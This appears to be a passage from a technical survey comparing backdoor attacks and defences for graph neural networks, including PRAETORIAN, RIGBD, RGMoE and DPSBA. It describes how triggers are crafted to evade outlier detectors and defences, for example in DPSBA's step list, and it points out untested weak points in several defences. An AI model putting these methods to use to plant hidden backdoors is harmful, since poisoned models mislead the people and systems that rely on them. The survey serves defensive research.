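The external test hides a node's features from a classifier trained on the poisoned graph and measures how much its neighbours' predictions change. The score is

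$$S_{\text{ext}}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \left(\mathrm{KL}(p_j, \bar{p}_j) + \mathrm{JS}(p_j, \bar{p}_j)\right)$$

where $p_j$ and $\bar{p}_j$ are the neighbour's class probabilities before and after. KL is the divergence that RIGBD uses, and JS is a symmetric version with an upper limit. Suppose a trigger node has one neighbour, the victim, whose probability of the target class falls from 0.95 to 0.05 when the trigger disappears. The score is about 3.1. If the same node also had two neighbours that did not change, the average would be about 1.0. Adding trigger nodes can therefore weaken the external signal, but it also gives the internal test more of a pattern to find.

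PRAETORIAN combines the scores and passes them along the graph's edges, so that high-scoring trigger nodes raise the scores of the victims connected to them. It then checks whether the scores form two groups and sets a cutoff at the largest gap near the top. If they do not form two groups, it flags nothing, which should prevent many false alarms on a clean graph. Finally, it trains a classifier on the remaining nodes while also training it not to give the target label to the flagged victims and triggers.

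### The attacker's dilemma

Yang, Tang and colleagues support the two tests with a theorem. Let Δ be the change that a whole trigger makes to the victim's class scores. They split it into EI, the sum of what each trigger node does alone, and IC, whatever the nodes do only in combination. Suppose each of two nodes raises the target score by 1 alone, but together they raise it by 6. EI is 2 and IC is 4. In general,

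$$\Delta = EI + IC, \qquad \|\Delta\| \le \|EI\| + \|IC\|$$

If an effective attack needs a change of at least Θ, at least one of the two parts must be Θ/2 or more, so an attacker cannot make both small.

The theorem does not guarantee detection, because PRAETORIAN does not measure EI and IC directly. Its internal score measures how predictable a node's features are, whereas IC measures the combined effect of several nodes. Trigger nodes with random features could have a strong combined effect even though their features are hard to predict.

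Each test caught attacks that the other missed. On OGB-arxiv, GTA still had an ASR of 96% with the internal test alone, while UGBA and DPGBA had ASRs of 99% and 93% with the external test alone. Using both tests cut the ASR of all three attacks to 0.05% or less.

The main tests cover GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and a random subgraph attack on Cora, PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. PRAETORIAN reduced the average attack success rate from 85% to 0.55%, and the highest of its 16 results was 3.7%. The average was 35% with GNNGuard, 53% with outlier detection, 55% with RIGBD and 62% with Prune.

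### Attacks designed against PRAETORIAN

Yang, Tang and colleagues count nine attacks in total, and the other five are adaptive. The table shows results for four of them.

| Adaptive attack | ASR without defence | ASR with PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|---|
| One-node, clean-label DPGBA, 10 victims | 54% | 18% |
| The same attack with 160 victims | 81% | 0% |
| Triggers trained against a copy of the defence model | 98% | 0% |
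| Weak triggers in training, full-strength ones at test time | 85% | 0% |
| UGBA with several target labels | 96% | 2% |

The one-node attack came closest to working against PRAETORIAN, which found only 28% of the victims when there were ten. A single-node trigger has no internal pattern, and a victim that already belongs to the target class barely changes when the trigger is removed. Detection improved with more victims because the trigger left more evidence.

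Training the triggers against a copy of the defence model did not keep the backdoor working, but accuracy on Cora was only 68% after the defence, compared with about 84% for an ordinary clean model. A model trained on clean data was only 66% accurate when the test graph contained these triggers, so the loss came mainly from their effect on nearby nodes at test time, which removing a backdoor from the model does not prevent.

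The fifth attack exploits the gap between the theorem and the internal score by adding strong random noise to the trigger features. It also spreads its influence across more victims. On Cora, PRAETORIAN kept the attack success rate below 20% with up to 40 victims. An attacker could still push the rate above 80% by using at least 80 victims or a very large trigger, but this reduced accuracy by at least ten points.

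The published summary of this dilemma uses the Cora figure. On PubMed, the attacker could reach the same ASR with 640 victims or 50-node triggers while accuracy fell by only about two points. Yang, Tang and colleagues reply that a simple check of each node's neighbour count would reveal so many additions. That may be right, but the dilemma then depends on that check rather than on the loss of accuracy.

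PRAETORIAN has two other untested weak points. First, it ignores any suspicious label with fewer than five high-scoring nodes, on the theory that a model needs repeated examples to learn a trigger. The smallest attack tested had ten victims, so it is unknown whether four could be enough. Second, PRAETORIAN was not tested against SPEAR, which appeared a year earlier. PRAETORIAN assumes that the attacker attaches trigger nodes to the victim, whereas SPEAR alters the victim's features instead. That might still affect one of PRAETORIAN's scores, but no result shows that it would.

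The scoring takes 43 seconds on Cora and 26 minutes on OGB-arxiv. Yang, Tang and colleagues also warn of false alarms for naturally influential nodes, such as hubs. In a payment network, these could include legitimate banks.

### Five sets of results for RIGBD

PRAETORIAN's lead over RIGBD is hard to interpret because RIGBD's results vary so much between papers. The table lists the ASR reported for RIGBD on OGB-arxiv, starting with the figures from the paper that introduced it. The last row comes from *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (Feng, Ma and Dai, 2025), which proposes the mixture-of-experts defence described next.

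| Who ran the test | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIGBD's designers | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Ding and colleagues | 54% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Pan, Chen and colleagues | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| Yang, Tang and colleagues | 95% | 0.00% | 61% |
| Feng and colleagues | 50% | 0.11% | 0.74% |

RIGBD's designers used 565 victims on this dataset, as did Pan and colleagues and Yang, Tang and colleagues, so the number of victims cannot explain why their results differ. Yang, Tang and colleagues suggest that RIGBD is sensitive to attack strength. In one test, using 10 victims instead of 40 and a lower similarity setting raised UGBA's ASR against RIGBD from 0.4% to 92%.

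They also blame dense triggers, which can keep working through the remaining edges when some are removed. If three edges join a trigger to its victim and each has an even chance of surviving, all three disappear in only one round out of eight on average. This explanation is plausible for DPGBA, but it concerns strong attacks, whereas the first concerns weak ones.

RIGBD's failure against SPEAR depends less on such details. RIGBD tests for triggers by removing edges, and a SPEAR attack has no trigger edge for it to find under any settings.

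### A mixture of experts

Feng and colleagues' defence, RGMoE, trains many small GNNs, called experts, together with a router that chooses which experts handle each node. It does not try to remove the trigger. The hope is that some experts will happen to ignore whatever the attacker changed.

An ordinary mixture of experts already contains a few robust experts. Feng and colleagues trained one with 48 experts on OGB-arxiv and attacked it with UGBA. About a fifth of the experts were robust, with an ASR below 20%, but the router sent them fewer than 20% of samples. Choosing eight experts at random would be little better, because on average fewer than two would be robust and the rest could outvote them.

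RGMoE changes both the experts and the router. For each expert, it estimates how much information each neighbour contributes to a node's representation, and it penalises pairs of experts that rely on the same neighbours. Suppose a victim has two real neighbours and one trigger node. One expert relies on them in the proportions 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and another in the proportions 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The cosine similarity of these lists is 0.26, so the penalty would be small or zero. The trigger would probably mislead the first expert but not the second.

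RGMoE trains its router using disagreement among the experts, which should be higher on a perturbed node because only some experts follow the trigger. It sums the KL divergence of each expert's prediction from the average prediction, and treats a node as suspect if the total is more than one standard deviation above the mean. For suspect nodes, it trains the router to match the experts' average prediction, optionally with less weight on the class originally predicted. This makes the router less confident in the majority prediction and gives more influence to experts that disagree with it. RGMoE requires neither trusted data nor identification of the target label.

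The defence kept the ASR of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to at most 3.2% on four datasets, with most results below 2%. Clean accuracy was usually close to or above that of an undefended GNN. With only 12 experts, DPGBA's ASR exceeded 25% on Cora, PubMed and OGB-arxiv, but with 48 it was close to zero.

The same model also defends against attacks that only try to lower accuracy. The table gives accuracy on OGB-arxiv. The clean models differ because Feng and colleagues ran the two attacks in separate experiments.

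| Attack | Ordinary GNN, no attack | Ordinary GNN, attacked | RGMoE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker changes 3% of edges | 64.5% | 48.8% | 53.6% |
| Attacker changes 10% of edges | 64.5% | 34.5% | 39.9% |
| Attacker injects fake nodes | 62.3% | 58.8% | 63.3% |

RGMoE did best in each of these comparisons, but with 10% of edges changed, it recovered only about five of the 30 points that the ordinary GNN lost. This may be partly because a backdoor trigger occupies a small part of a victim's neighbourhood, whereas large-scale edge changes can leave an expert without any reliable group of neighbours.

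All three backdoor attacks predate RGMoE, and none targets its router. SPEAR is again absent, though it was already public. Making experts rely on different neighbours would not obviously help against SPEAR, because its trigger is in the node's own features, which every expert uses. An attacker could also spread several trigger nodes around a victim, so that experts that ignore one are more likely to rely on another.

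### DPSBA: whole graphs that pass as clean

In graph classification, the trigger has to change the representation of a whole graph, so older attacks often used large or rare subgraphs. In *Stealthy Yet Effective*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an outlier detector on the AIDS dataset and found that graphs with random, GTA or motif triggers had clearly higher anomaly scores than clean graphs.

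They found that the older attacks could be detected because a rare subgraph makes the structure unusual and a changed label no longer matches the rest of the graph. Using common motifs instead made the attacks harder to detect but less effective, and keeping the correct labels lowered both the detection rate and the attack success rate (ASR).

DPSBA tries to avoid this trade-off:

1. Select graphs from the target class that a clean model finds hard to classify. The model has more reason to use the trigger when the rest of the graph gives it little help.
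2. In each graph, find the nodes with the most neighbours, then keep those whose removal changes the model's output most.
3. Replace these nodes with a trigger from two small networks, one for its edges and one for its features.
4. Train the networks to produce the target label and also to fool two detectors, one that looks for unusual structure and one that looks for unusual features.
5. Retrain the detectors and the attacker's own model as the triggers change, and repeat.

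The attacker changes no labels and does not need to know the design of the defender's model.

Wang, Sun and colleagues derive a connection between how closely poisoned graphs match clean ones and how well any detector can tell them apart. The total variation distance δ is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one set of graphs. The detector's area under the curve (AUC) can then be at most

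$$\mathrm{AUC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \delta - \frac{\delta^2}{2}$$

If δ is 0.2, no score calculated from a single graph can have an AUC above 0.68. This limit would apply to an explanation score as well as to an outlier detector.

However, the attacker cannot reduce δ to zero, because the model could not learn to respond to the trigger if triggered and clean graphs were indistinguishable. The distance must be larger still once the backdoor is in use. If the model gives the target label to 90% of triggered graphs from other classes but only 5% of clean graphs from those classes, the two groups must be at least 0.85 apart. DPSBA's detectors can miss this difference because they do not use what the backdoored model has learned. A defence that uses the backdoored model may be more likely to detect it.

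DPSBA kept a high attack success rate on the PROTEINS, AIDS, FRANKENSTEIN and ENZYMES datasets while substantially lowering anomaly scores. The evaluation measures attack success rate, the loss of clean accuracy and the AUC of outlier detectors. It does not show how well the attack would work against GraphProt's vote or GCleaner's unlearning, neither of which needs the whole graph to look unusual. CoGBD, PRAETORIAN and RGMoE protect node classification, while DPSBA targets graph classification, so their tests do not cover it either. Yang, Tang and colleagues suggest that PRAETORIAN could measure the influence of whole subgraphs instead of single nodes, but leave this to future work.

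Molecular graphs can be checked against the rules of chemistry, which a general outlier detector does not do. Carbon normally forms four bonds, so a fully connected trigger of six carbon atoms, with five bonds each, is chemically impossible. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) proposes ChemGuard, which applies chemical checks before a molecule enters the training set. It also introduces ChemBack, an attack whose triggers are chemically valid and keep a high ASR across several GNN designs. ChemGuard can therefore limit attackers to plausible molecules without ruling out backdoors.

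The same paper tested defences that act after poisoned molecules have entered training, including Spectral Signatures, an image defence that looks for samples with unusual representations inside the model. It had a larger effect on attacks whose poisoned samples stood apart than on UGBA and DPGBA, which were designed to blend in.

### Link prediction has attacks but no defence of its own

No published defence appears to be designed for backdoors in link prediction. Zhang, Ma and Dai describe two attacks. One connects a single trigger node to both nodes of an unlinked pair, so that the model predicts a link between them. The other starts from a small random graph of the two target nodes and two injected ones.

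A shared neighbour can give two nodes more similar representations. Suppose a model scores a possible link by taking the dot product of the two nodes' representations. Two isolated nodes with features (2, 0) and (0, 2) score zero. If the attacker connects both to a node with features (4, 4) and each node averages its features with its neighbour's, their representations become (3, 2) and (2, 3), and the score rises to 12. In a social network, the attacker could use this to get a fraudulent account recommended to chosen users.

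Node-level defences do not transfer easily to link prediction, because the model has to learn the edges themselves. Prune would delete links between dissimilar nodes, including the unexpected connections that make a recommendation useful. In three quarters of rounds, RIGBD's random edge dropping would break a trigger that needs both of its edges. But it would just as often break the connection between two people through a real mutual friend, which may be a good reason for the model to predict that they know each other. A defence would have to distinguish a planted shared neighbour from a real one.

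### Foundation models, text, generators and continual learning

A graph foundation model is a GNN that a developer trains on many graphs and users then adapt to their own tasks. CoGBD, PRAETORIAN and RGMoE all need the poisoned training graph, which a user who downloads such a model does not have. The user can fine-tune the model, but *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* describes an attack that survives fine-tuning. The user may also choose the labels only after downloading the model, so a defence that begins by looking for a target label could not start until the labels are chosen.

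In a text-attributed graph, each node carries a document or message, which a language model converts into features. An attacker who edits the text is using a feature trigger, so CoGBD's comparison with neighbours might apply. However, its tests used fixed lists of numbers, and changing a few words might shift the features only slightly. People can read the suspect text, which gives the defender an advantage over a chemist looking for a trigger in a molecule.

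Few existing defences carry over directly to graph generators. A backdoored generator produces graphs the attacker wants when a trigger is present. RIGBD, PRAETORIAN's external test and RGMoE's router all compare class probabilities, which a generator does not have. Extra training on clean graphs does carry over, but it hardly weakened the attack on diffusion models described earlier.

In continual learning, a model learns a series of tasks as new data arrives, and an attacker may poison only the first. *BadGCL* (November 2026) studies a backdoor meant to persist through later, clean tasks. It reports that no established defence addresses this case, so it tests five methods designed for other settings. Two of them, outlier detection and RIGBD, clean the first graph before training continues. Another method, A²GBD, purifies the graph and could suppress the attack only by heavily changing edges,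 features or the model's confidence, which also disrupted ordinary message passing.

*BadGCL* says DShield needs to know the target label, but DShield includes a step for inferring it. A defender who keeps the early training data could therefore try DShield on the first task. A defender who has deleted that data, perhaps for privacy reasons, would have to find the backdoor in the model itself.
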